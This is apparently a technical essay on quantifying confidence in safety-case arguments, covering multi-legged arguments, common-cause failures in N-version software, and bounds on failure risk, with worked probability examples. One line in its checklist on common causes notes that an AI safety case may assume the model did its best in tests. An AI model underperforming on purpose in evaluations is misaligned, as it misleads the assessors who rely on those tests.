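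The trouble is that the multiplication treats a failure of independence as a failure of the whole argument. If the two methods turn out to share all their weaknesses, the second one is redundant, but the evidence from testing is as good as before. Any fault that could mislead both methods is already part of the 5% doubt about testing. An assessor can allow for both possibilities by using the product of doubts if the methods are independent and the higher single figure if they are not:

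90% × 99.5% + 10% × 95% = 99.05%

This assumes that learning whether the methods are independent would not change the assessor's confidence in testing. Even without the calculation, confidence should not fall below 95% merely because the second method might be redundant. Bloomfield and Rushby's 89.5% is a safe lower bound, but it would be a poor guide to whether static analysis is worth its cost, and they recommend the method behind it for that sort of decision.

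### Does a list of hazards form a partition?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe their method as "simple, systematic and sound". Nobody seems to have published a reply to it. In June 2026, Diemert and Weber compared the effort required by three other quantitative methods. The objection below is therefore our own analysis from elementary probability, and other researchers have not yet examined it in print.

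A weighted average follows from probability theory if the partitions are situations of which exactly one will arise, and the weights are their probabilities. Suppose an infusion pump has an 80% chance of running on mains power throughout an infusion and a 20% chance of running on its battery. The assessor is 99% confident that the pump is accurate on mains power and 90% confident that it is accurate on its battery. Confidence that the infusion will be accurate is then 80% of 99% plus 20% of 90%, or 97.2%. Multiplying 99% by 90% would be a mistake, because the infusion will use only one power source.

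Over several years on a ward, the pump will run on both mains power and its battery, so a hospital needs the stronger claim that it is accurate on both. Confidence in this claim cannot be more than 90%. The subclaims and the confidence in each are the same as before, but the average no longer applies. Similarly, an aircraft is in the air, on the ground or in transition at any given moment, but it passes through all three modes on every flight. Averaging over the modes could give the probability that the aircraft is safe at a random moment, but not the probability that it is safe for a whole flight.

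Hazards and components meet the condition less well than operating conditions do. The pump's motor and air detector must both work during the same infusion, and the same pump needs adequate controls against both overdose and air. Each scenario in the rectangle specifies whether both kinds of control are adequate, so the scenarios can't be divided into an overdose group and an air group. For the 1,000 pumps imagined earlier, any weighted average of the two 90% figures is 90%, but the chance that a pump is safe in both respects is 85.5%.

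The gap can be much wider if confidence in the two controls differs. The table compares the weighted average with the probability that both hazards are under control. The range in the fourth column covers every way the two subclaims could be related.

| Confidence that each hazard is controlled | Weights | Weighted average | Both controlled: possible range | Both controlled: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
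| 90% and 90% | 50% and 50% | 90% | 80% to 90% | 81% |
| 99% and 80% | 50% and 50% | 89.5% | 79% to 80% | 79.2% |
| 99% and 80% | 90% and 10% | 97.1% | 79% to 80% | 79.2% |
| 99% and 50% | 90% and 10% | 94.1% | 49% to 50% | 49.5% |

A weighted average is always at least as high as its lowest figure, while the probability that every claim holds can never be higher than that figure. The average can therefore err only towards too much confidence. In the third row, an assessor could report 97.1% confidence that the pump is safe while having only 80% confidence that it is safe from air. Those two beliefs contradict each other, because a safe pump must be safe from air.

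Bloomfield and Rushby partly anticipate the problem by making their partitions "Hazard 1 alone", "Hazard 2 alone" and everything else. These situations are mutually exclusive on a single occasion, so an average weighted by their probabilities would be valid for a claim about that occasion. But their example weights the situations by their shares of the risk, not by their probabilities, and a rare hazard can carry most of the risk if it is deadly enough. Also, a claim that a system is acceptably safe normally covers its whole working life, in which it may meet both hazards at different times.

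The average is useful when each hazard is weighted by its share of the risk. Suppose that overdose accounts for 90% of the pump's risk and air for 10%, and that an adequate control removes all the risk from its hazard. With 99% and 80% confidence in the two controls, the assessor should expect 97.1% of the risk to be under control, however the controls are related. This figure could help developers decide where to spend their money, but a regulator who read it as the probability that the top claim is true would be badly misled. If a small uncontrolled hazard would be tolerable, the developers can include a limit on total risk in the claim, which they would then have to support with an internal assessment.

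Checking the logic first offers some protection. Reviewers would probably not accept a subclaim as true at 50% confidence, which rules out the last row of the table. The check does less against a long list of subclaims that are each fairly convincing. If there are 20 hazards, with 95% confidence that each is under control, a reviewer might accept every subclaim, and their average is 95% whatever the weights. For the claim that all 20 are under control, the product rule gives 36%, while the doubts add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is 0%.

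An assessor could also raise this objection within the method, because the side-claim for a partitioned step is that the partitions are disjoint and complete. An assessor who saw that two hazards were not mutually exclusive situations could reject that claim. The risk is that people will check the list of hazards only for duplicates and gaps. A good list can have neither and still not be a partition in the sense the theorem requires. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves average confidence in a program's specification, its test results and the means of judging those results, which are parts of one argument and not alternative situations.

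Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) treat such splits more strictly in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, though their paper is not a reply to Bloomfield and Rushby. They too choose the calculation according to the purpose of each step. When developers "divide and conquer" a complex claim, Herd and colleagues require all the subclaims to hold at once, and one of the subclaims in their example is that a hazard has been mitigated. They reserve the more generous rules for alternative safety measures, where any one would be enough, and for several pieces of evidence about the same claim. Their rule for subclaims that must all hold assumes that the evidence for each is independent, which they note is often untrue in practice, for example when several measurements come from the same dataset or AI model.

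## How much does a second line of argument add?

Engineers often support an important claim with two complete lines of argument, called legs. An argument with two or more legs for the same claim is multi-legged. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) explain in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* that a claim can survive a flaw in one leg if each leg has independent evidence. How much confidence the extra leg adds depends on what each leg assumes and whether those assumptions could be false together.

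### Why more of the same evidence is not enough

If the developers of the hospital pump tested it with water instead of the thicker drug, another 5,000 hours of testing with water would not reduce the doubt about how the pump performs with the drug. More tests reduce the doubt that comes from too few hours of operation, but not the doubt about whether the test conditions resemble those on the ward.

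*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives a simple model of this, first presented in 2003. The example is the software of a protection system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. The claim is that the software's probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000, and the evidence is 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. A system with a failure probability of exactly one in 1,000 would have a 1% chance of passing them all. An assessor who began by treating every failure probability as equally likely would end with 99% confidence in the claim.

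That 99% rests on an assumption, which is that the simulated demands are independent of one another and truly represent the demands the system will meet in operation. Call the doubt that the evidence leaves when the assumption holds *a*, and the probability that the assumption is false *p*. The claim can then be false in two ways. The assumption may hold and the evidence mislead by chance, which contributes a(1 − p), or the assumption may be false, which contributes at most p:

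doubt in the claim ≤ a(1 − p) + p

The bound is cautious because it treats the claim as false whenever the assumption is false. With *a* and *p* both at 1%, the bound is 1.99%, so 1% doubt about the assumption roughly doubles the doubt in the claim.

The table applies the formula to longer and shorter tests of the same system, with *p* fixed at 1%.

| Failure-free tests | Doubt if the assumption holds (*a*) | Upper bound on total doubt |
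|---|---|---|
| 2,302 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 4,603 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 6,905 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 9,206 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Doubling the test from 4,603 demands to 9,206 cuts *a* by a factor of 100 but only halves the total. Further testing cannot take the bound below 1%. If *p* is 10%, the model never gives more than 90% confidence, however long the test. A stricter claim requires longer tests but does not change this limit. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists about 46,000 failure-free tests for a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, again at 99% confidence.

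The assessor should also set *p* after seeing the results, because a long run without failures could come from easy tests as well as from a reliable system.

Getting past the limit requires a leg that rests on a different assumption. A second leg can also compensate for limited evidence in the first. If it isn't feasible to run enough tests, for example, a detailed analysis of the code may supply some of the missing confidence.

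### The forms that legs take

Bloomfield and Littlewood found four main forms in practice:

- **Proof and statistical testing.** Developers prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, and separately estimate its failure rate from tests. The proof assumes that the specification captures what the engineers really need, and the tests can expose a case where it does not.
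- **Process and product.** One leg argues from how well the developers worked, and the other from direct examination of the finished system.
- **Complex and simple.** A main leg carries most of the evidence, and a deliberately simple one covers its most serious weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rules for air traffic software.
- **Two teams.** Separate groups of experts analyse the same evidence without communicating.

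Independent assessment is the weakest candidate for a true second leg. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Commission, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) warn against confusing it with a separate leg, because the assessors mostly look at evidence that already exists. A fresh team may catch a mistake in judgement, but misleading test data may fool both teams.

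The forms also differ in the claim each leg supports. Proving that software has no faults of a certain kind is a much stronger result than showing that its failure probability is below one in 1,000. Only the testing leg addresses that figure directly, but the proof also supports it because software without faults would easily meet it.

### Sizewell B and Defence Standard 00-55

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was an early test of the approach. According to a ministerial answer to Parliament in October 1991 (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), the plans included a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that did not use computers. The secondary system was an extra defence for the reactor, while the legs were separate arguments that the primary system's software was good enough. The primary system had four channels, but all ran identical software, so a single fault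 could affect all four.

Nobody could calculate the reliability of that software from its design. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, therefore applied its "special case procedure", which normally required a multi-legged demonstration. One leg covered the quality of the development process, and the other covered the finished product. The buyer also commissioned an independent assessment comparable in scale to the developer's own work. The assessors used different techniques from the vendor's and produced new evidence, so part of their work became a separate leg, as Littlewood and colleagues note.

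The inspectorate had judged in 1991 that meeting the whole procedure would justify claiming a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000. The safety case needed only one in 1,000, and the assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software achieved that. Others wanted statistical testing on simulated demands as well, which they expected to increase confidence in the same figure but not to justify a lower one. Littlewood and colleagues could find no objective basis for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

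Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still uses two legs of argument. The first, production excellence, covers the standards, quality management and testing that the developers applied. The second, independent confidence building, is a thorough examination of the finished system by people independent of its suppliers, preferably using different methods. A stronger case on one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but "both legs need to be sound".

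For the planned protection software at Hinkley Point C, ONR (2022) inspected how the developers used a software tool called Funbase, to judge whether the work met the standard for production excellence. The company seeking approval for another design, the UK HPR1000, found significant shortfalls in the production excellence of its computing platform and, ONR reports, drew up a programme of work to address them. Under ONR's guide, extra analysis that repairs a weak production leg cannot also serve unchanged as the independent check, because the same work would then count twice. The developers would have to vary it, for example by analysing the code with a different tool.

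Defence Standard 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's standard for safety-critical software, favoured proof and statistical testing. The ministry issued a draft in 1989 after finding defects in software already in use. According to Bloomfield and Bishop's *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010), the full standard of 1997 was the first anywhere to explicitly require a software safety case. The paper summarises the standard's attitude to multi-legged arguments as "belt and braces rather than a wing and a prayer". The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete in 2005, expecting a broader standard, 00-56, to provide the guidance on software. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) describes that guidance as elusive and explains the decision to bring 00-55 back. The ministry's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015) announced the new interim issue to staff.

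None of these schemes included a way to calculate how much the second leg added. Bloomfield and Littlewood built their model because they knew of no formal theory behind a practice that engineers had followed for years.

### Two testing legs

Suppose a claim has two testing legs. Each leg's assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and its evidence leaves 10% doubt even if the assumption is true. Either leg alone then gives 81% confidence (90% × 90%). To combine them, the assessor also needs *r*, the probability that both assumptions are false.

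If *r* is 5%, then out of 1,000 such claims, both assumptions are false for 50, exactly one is false for 100, and both hold for 850. If only one assumption holds, the argument rests on that leg alone, and the doubt is 10%. If neither holds, the model again treats the claim as false. If both hold, two valid legs should give more confidence than one, but Bloomfield and Littlewood conservatively assume that they give no more, so the doubt is still 10%. At most 10 + 50 + 85, or 145, of the 1,000 claims are then false, which gives 85.5% confidence.

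In general, at least one assumption holds with probability 1 − r, and the doubt is then *a*. Otherwise the doubt is total:

doubt in the claim ≤ a(1 − r) + r

This is the single-leg formula with *r* in place of *p*. On these premises, a second leg only reduces the chance that the argument has no valid assumption, and leaves the doubt from evidence unchanged. The gain in confidence is the difference between the two formulas, (1 − a)(p − r).

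If the assumptions are independent, *r* is 10% of 10%, or 1%, and confidence rises from 81% to 89.1%. In the example with *r* at 5%, learning that one assumption was false would raise the probability that the other was false from 10% to 50%. The gain in confidence is then only 4.5 points. If *r* is 10%, the two assumptions always fail together, so the second leg adds nothing and confidence stays at 81%.

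Engineers might do better than independence by designing one leg to avoid the known weaknesses of the other. If that halved *r* from 1% to 0.5%, confidence would rise only from 89.1% to 89.55%. Even if the assumptions could never fail together, confidence would reach only 90%, because the doubt from evidence would remain. Bloomfield and Littlewood also expect a drawback, since each leg would have to assume less and would probably need more evidence to support the same claim.

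*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) asks whether a developer with a fixed budget should pay for two different legs or one larger test. If both legs are tests and their assumptions are independent, doubling the number of failure-free tests roughly squares *a*, while adding a second leg of the same size replaces *p* with *p*². The second leg is therefore the better choice if *p* is larger than *a* and the worse one if *p* is smaller. In the example, *p* and *a* are equal, so either choice gives 89.1% confidence.

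If the developer chose the larger test, *a* would be 1% and *p* would still be 10%. Doubling the test again would raise confidence from 89.1% to just under 90%, while a second leg of the same size would raise it to 98%, or to 94% if *r* were 5%. A second leg is therefore most valuable after enough testing that the remaining doubt is mostly about the assumption.

The bound on confidence also depends heavily on the premise that two valid legs give no more confidence than one. Bloomfield and Littlewood try the opposite extreme, where the claim is certain if both assumptions hold. With independent assumptions, and *a* and *p* back at 10%, the bound rises from 89.1% to 97.2%. They say this premise may be unrealistically optimistic. The product of doubts gives 96.4%, between the two bounds, because it treats the legs' evidence as independent as well as their assumptions. Independent assumptions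 are not enough to justify that figure, because separate runs of tests on the same software might both miss the same rare fault.

Bloomfield and Littlewood describe the model as tentative and consider it hugely difficult to find values for its quantities. The quantity *r* is especially hard to judge because it concerns two mistakes that nobody has noticed. In a fuller model, Littlewood and Wright found that a second leg with entirely favourable results could even lower confidence.

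### Proof and testing together

The gain looks larger when one of the legs is a proof. Suppose developers prove that the protection software implements its formal specification. If the specification captures what the engineers need, then in the model the software has no faults and the claim is certain. The only doubt is about the specification, so if there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. The testing leg alone gives 81%, as before.

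With both legs, and independent assumptions, there are three possibilities to count:

- The specification is right, with probability 90%. The claim is then certain and adds no doubt.
- The specification is wrong but the tests are representative, with probability 9%. The testing leg leaves 10% doubt, which adds 0.9 points.
- Both assumptions are false, with probability 1%. The model treats the claim as false, which adds 1 point.

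The total doubt is at most 1.9%, so confidence is 98.1%. Adding a proof to the testing leg raises confidence by 17.1 points, compared with 8.1 for adding another testing leg. The 9-point difference comes entirely from the premise that a valid proof leaves no doubt. Two testing legs leave 10% doubt even when everything goes as planned, whereas a proof removes that doubt in the 90% of cases where the specification is right.

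The next table extends the comparison to other values of *r* and to two proofs that rest on different specifications. Every assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and the evidence in each testing leg leaves 10% doubt.

| Chance that both assumptions are false (*r*) | Two testing legs | Proof and testing | Two proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% | 99% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% | 95% |
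| 10% (always false together) | 81% | 90% | 90% |

Even the combination of proof and testing loses its advantage over the proof alone if the assumptions always fail together. At 5%, the combination leaves 5.5% doubt, nearly three times the 1.9% it would leave if the assumptions were independent. An assessor who reports 98.1% confidence is therefore relying both on the assumptions being independent and on a valid proof being conclusive.

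Even a proof may not be conclusive. To keep the model simple, Bloomfield and Littlewood leave out the possibility that the reasoning in a leg is wrong. A proof about source code may also miss a fault that the compiler introduces. ONR describes an independent leg for the protection system of the UK EPR reactor design that included compiler validation as well as statistical testing and static analysis. If a proof with a correct specification still left 5% doubt, the combined figure could fall from 98.1% to 93.6%, even with independent assumptions.

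The legs can also affect each other through their evidence. If the software fails a single test in a way that the proof had ruled out, the failure invalidates the proof leg and leaves only the testing leg. Testing could still support the claim on its own, since by Bloomfield and Littlewood's figures, one failure alongside 6,635 successful demands would give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. According to Littlewood and Wright, the British nuclear industry would still reject the system, because it treats any failure in these tests as unacceptable, whatever the statistics imply. ONR takes a similar view of faults that the independent checks find. If there are many, the developer has to correct them, re-examine the whole production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence.

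## When do separate arguments fail together?

The benefit of a second leg depends on the chance that the assumptions behind both legs are false. That chance is high if the legs have a common cause of failure, which is a single error or fact that would make both fail. A common cause lowers confidence in a claim that rests on two legs, although it raises confidence when the claim needs two premises to be true.

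### The double effect of a common cause

If two claims each have 90% confidence, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, as with the pump's two hazards. It is 80% if the claims are never false together and 90% if they are always false together. In general:

P(both true) = 80% + P(both false)

A common cause therefore raises the chance that both claims hold by as many percentage points as it raises the chance that both fail. The table applies this to a conclusion that needs both claims and to one for which either claim is enough.

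| Chance that both claims are false | Confidence if the conclusion needs both | Confidence if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (never false together) | 80% | 100% |
| 1% (independent) | 81% | 99% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% (always false together) | 90% | 90% |

A real case contains both kinds of step, so the effect of a common cause depends on which steps it links. Suppose either of two legs is enough to support a claim, and each leg needs all ten of its leaves to hold, with 99% confidence in each leaf. If all 20 leaves are independent, each leg has 90.4% confidence and the claim has 99.1%. If the leaves within a leg always fail together but the legs are independent, the claim has 99.99%. If the ten leaves of one leg are independent but the other leg rests on the same ten facts, the second leg adds nothing and the claim has 90.4%. If all 20 leaves always fail together, the claim has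 99%, almost the same as with full independence, because the common cause raises confidence in each leg but removes the benefit of having a second one.

### Programs written by separate teams

The best evidence on how often separate efforts fail together comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. The case for this rested on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently. If they did, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together only once in a million demands.

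Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

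The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. At least three programs failed on 704 of those tests, and eight failed on two of them.

Distance between the teams did little to prevent shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and a California program failed all of the same tests. The California program failed 936 tests in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

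About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. For example, each program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these. The specification did not cause the shared faults, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Inexperience does not fully explain them either, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

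The experiment covered one problem and short programs, none much over 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Extra versions can still improve reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that Knight and Leveson also examined every possible group of three versions voting on an answer. On average, these groups were about ten times as reliable as a single version, though some were considerably worse than some single programs.

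N-version programming was long used mainly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are now experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made code cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, they could share the errors it tends to make.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

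Why would programmers who never spoke to each other make the same mistakes? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that does not require any contact between them. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Define the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. For any particular input, two programs chosen at random fail independently, so the chance that both fail is the difficulty squared. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of joint failure is the average of the squares, and this is larger than the square of the average:

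P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini illustrate the formula with an invented example. Every program that teams might write handles 99% of demands correctly, but four rare kinds of demand cause 10%, 60%, 70% and 30% of those programs to fail. A single program then fails on 0.58% of demands on average. Two programs both fail on 0.37% of demands, more than 100 times the roughly 0.003% expected if their failures were independent. When the first program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.58% to 64%.

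The same reasoning applies to the legs of an argument. Two teams of analysts may work separately and still overlook the same rare operating condition because it is hard to think of. Littlewood and Wright also draw this lesson from the research, and would be sceptical of anyone who claimed 99% confidence from two legs that give 90% each.

Different methods may help more than different people. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the formula gives way to a covariance:

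P(both fail) = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in an experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

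If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair with one program from each may fail more often than two programs written with method A. The theory therefore supports choosing different methods of similar quality, but it does not give a figure for how often the resulting pair will fail.

That figure is also hard to get from testing. To confirm that two programs fail together only once in a million demands, engineers would have to run millions of demands on the pair. That would measure the pair's reliability directly, so they would not need to assume independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it instead.

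### A testing leg and a verification leg

Littlewood and Wright studied the same problem in arguments using a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain quantities with tables that give the probability of each quantity for every state of the quantities it depends on. As before, the claim is that a protection system's probability of failure on demand is below one in 1,000. One leg of the argument is about 4,600 tests without a failure, and the other is verification that the program meets its specification. The means of judging whether a test passed is called an oracle.

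The testing and verification legs use different techniques, but an error in the specification can undermine both. Whoever writes the oracle (the answers used to judge the tests) is likely to rely on the specification and may copy its errors. A system is also more likely to be unreliable if its specification is wrong. The network includes the pessimistic assumptions that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification and always passes tests judged by a wrong oracle.

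The doubt left by the two legs depends greatly on whether the oracle would be wrong when the specification is. The expert whose beliefs the network represents is 80% sure that the specification is right, and verification against a right specification never makes a mistake, so the remaining doubt comes from the 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The two legs together leave 0.022% doubt about the claim if the oracle would still be right in that case, and 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if it would be wrong too. Verification alone would also leave 9.8%, so the 4,600 tests add nothing in the second case. If the oracle instead has a 20% chance of being wrong whether or not the specification is, the same formula gives 2.4%.

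In a more favourable example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. The second leg therefore removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, but multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%. The example also relies on the unusual belief that the oracle is more likely to be wrong if the specification is right (62%) than if the specification is wrong (29%). These figures are from Littlewood and Wright's printed table of probabilities. Their text implies the opposite link, that errors in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together, but only the link in the table reproduces the 4.5%. With no link and everything else unchanged, their formula gives 6.9%. With an equally strong link in the direction the text implies, it gives 9.1%.

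In another of their examples, the specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together, which is more plausible than the opposite. Each is 80% likely to be right, and the chance that both are wrong is 10%, compared with 4% if they were independent. Testing alone leaves 7.4% doubt, and adding verification reduces this only to 6.2%.

### When good news lowers confidence

Adding a successful leg can even lower confidence in the claim. In one example, an expert starts with 80% confidence. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. But if the expert sees the test results first and then learns that verification also succeeded, confidence falls from 99.96% to 96.7%.

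Among 3,000 systems that match the expert's beliefs, only about one would have a wrong specification, because the expert is almost certain that any given specification is right. That system's oracle would almost certainly be wrong too.

1. About 2,350 systems pass the tests. Nearly all of them are good enough to meet the claim. The system with the wrong specification is probably dangerous, but it passes too because its oracle misses the failures. The chance that a system that passed is a dangerous one is then less than one in 2,000.
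2. Verification is far stricter than the claim, since in this example a program with a right specification has almost no chance of passing unless it is perfect. The expert believes that only about 1% of programs are perfect, and verification sometimes rejects even those. About 25 of the good systems pass.
3. The system with the wrong specification passes verification automatically. It is now one of about 26, so the chance that the specification is wrong has risen to nearly 4%.

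Verification has ruled out almost all the good systems but not the bad one. The expert thought a system was so unlikely to pass verification with a correct specification that a pass is evidence that the specification is wrong.

Favorable evidence can also lower confidence in an argument with only one leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce an expert's confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the expert comes to suspect that the test oracle is missing failures.

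Littlewood and Wright found these examples by searching numerically for odd results, and they doubt that the beliefs behind the two-legged one are realistic. The expert must be nearly certain about the specification and also think that an unreliable system would probably fail on almost every demand. The example also assumes that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification, which strengthens the effect, but a real verifier might notice that the specification made no sense. They could not find the reverse case, in which successful testing lowers confidence after successful verification. They leave open whether real experts ever hold beliefs that would produce such results.

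The examples are still a reason to check a result that looks too good. If a program passes verification when others of its kind almost never do, the assessor should re-examine the specification before counting the result as support.

### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have studied a more general form of the question. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal, but the thesis has exceptions.

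Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that several positive results from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than the same number from independent instruments. In their model, an unreliable instrument gives random answers, so getting the same answer repeatedly from one instrument is evidence that it works. Using several instruments once each doesn't provide this evidence.

This depends on how unreliable instruments behave. A badly calibrated flow meter gives the same wrong reading every time, so its consistency is no evidence that it is accurate. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, modelled unreliable instruments as biased rather than random and found that fully independent sources then always give stronger support than a fully shared one. When he allowed sources to be partly independent, however, more independence did not always give stronger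 support.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found exceptions even with sources that are probably reliable. In one example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the source has a 75% chance of being reliable and an 8% chance of being biased towards positive reports. The source reports that a predicted effect has occurred, which raises confidence in the hypothesis to 79%. A second report from the same source about the same effect leaves confidence at 79%. But if the source instead reports that a different predicted effect has also occurred, confidence falls to 67%.

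The fall has a similar explanation to the fall in Littlewood and Wright's network. Each effect is uncommon, occurring 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. Two reports of success are therefore more likely to come from a source that always reports success than from two uncommon effects in a row. The probability that the source is biased in this way rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

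Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety of evidence thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Under their least favourable definition of variety, a small increase in variety fails to strengthen support in about 28% of the combinations of values they examined. Some combinations are much more realistic than others, so exceptions could be more or less common than this in practice. Osimani and Landes point out in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that the result also depends on how the model treats bad sources. For an assessor, a new kind of test run by the same laboratory may therefore be worth less than the same test run by a different one.

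### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplication is justified for one arrangement, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012) describe in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A protection system has two channels, each able to shut down the plant alone. Channel A is complex and might fail, while Channel B is so simple that it may contain no faults, in which case it will never fail.

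The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and channel B can fail only if it is imperfect. The cautious assumption is that an imperfect channel B fails every time channel A does. This gives:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If channel A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that channel B is imperfect, the system's probability of failure on demand is at most one in 100,000.

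Eckhardt and Lee's objection does not apply because the second probability is the chance that channel B is imperfect, meaning that it has a fault, and whether it has one was settled when engineers built it. A hard demand makes channel A more likely to fail, but it cannot introduce a fault into channel B. If an assessor knows how often channel A fails, learning that channel B is imperfect does not change that figure.

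Multiplying the two probabilities is safe when both are known, but in practice an assessor is unsure of both, and one mistake could make both estimates wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the requirements for both channels contain the same serious mistake. Without the mistake, channel A fails once in 10,000 demands and channel B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. With it, channel A fails once in 100 demands and channel B is certainly imperfect. On average, channel A's failure probability is 0.109% and the chance that channel B is imperfect is 10.9%. Multiplying these averages gives about one failure in 8,400 demands. The correct bound is about one in 1,000, found by multiplying the probabilities within each situation before averaging.

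### How to look for a common cause

An assessor can rarely measure how often two legs would fail together, but a few questions help to reveal whether they might.

- What do both legs take for granted? It may be a specification, a list of hazards or a description of how people will use the system. In an AI safety case, it may be that the model did its best in the tests.
- If the assumption behind one leg proved false, how much would doubt about the other grow? The more it would grow, the less the second leg adds.
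- Which parts of the problem would any competent team find hard? Knight and Leveson put this to their programmers in a questionnaire, and the answers were surprisingly similar. A second leg is most useful if its method avoids those parts.
- What has passed between the teams? Separate teams may use the same textbooks, tools or data, or receive the same corrections to a specification. Keeping them apart has a cost, though. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because the restrictions would have hampered communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.
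- Would the result have looked just as good if the means of judging it were wrong? Developers can find out by planting known faults in a copy of the system and seeing whether the oracle notices them.
- Has one leg ever revealed a fault that the other should have caught? If so, the assessor should find out why the other leg missed it, and what else it could have missed for the same reason.

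## What level of risk can an uncertain argument rule out?

Some doubt about an argument remains even after an assessor has looked for common causes, and that doubt limits the level of risk the argument can rule out. Suppose developers claim that a reactor's protection system has a probability of failure on demand below one in a million, and an assessor is 99% confident in the claim. The assessor should not put the chance that the system fails when the reactor next needs it at one in a million, because the system could be far less reliable if the claim is false.

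### Combining the claim with the doubt

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated how high the chance of failure could be. Let p be the claimed limit on the failure probability, and x the doubt about the claim. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the chance of failure is at most p. With probability x the claim is false, and in the worst case the system is then certain to fail. Adding the two gives:

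P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − x) × p + x = p + x − px

For the reactor, p is one in a million and x is 1%, so the bound is just over 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt, x. The table gives the bound for other values of p and x.

| Confidence in the claim | Claim: below 1 in 1,000 | Claim: below 1 in 10,000 | Claim: below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
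| 99% | 1 in 91 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 909 | 1 in 999 |
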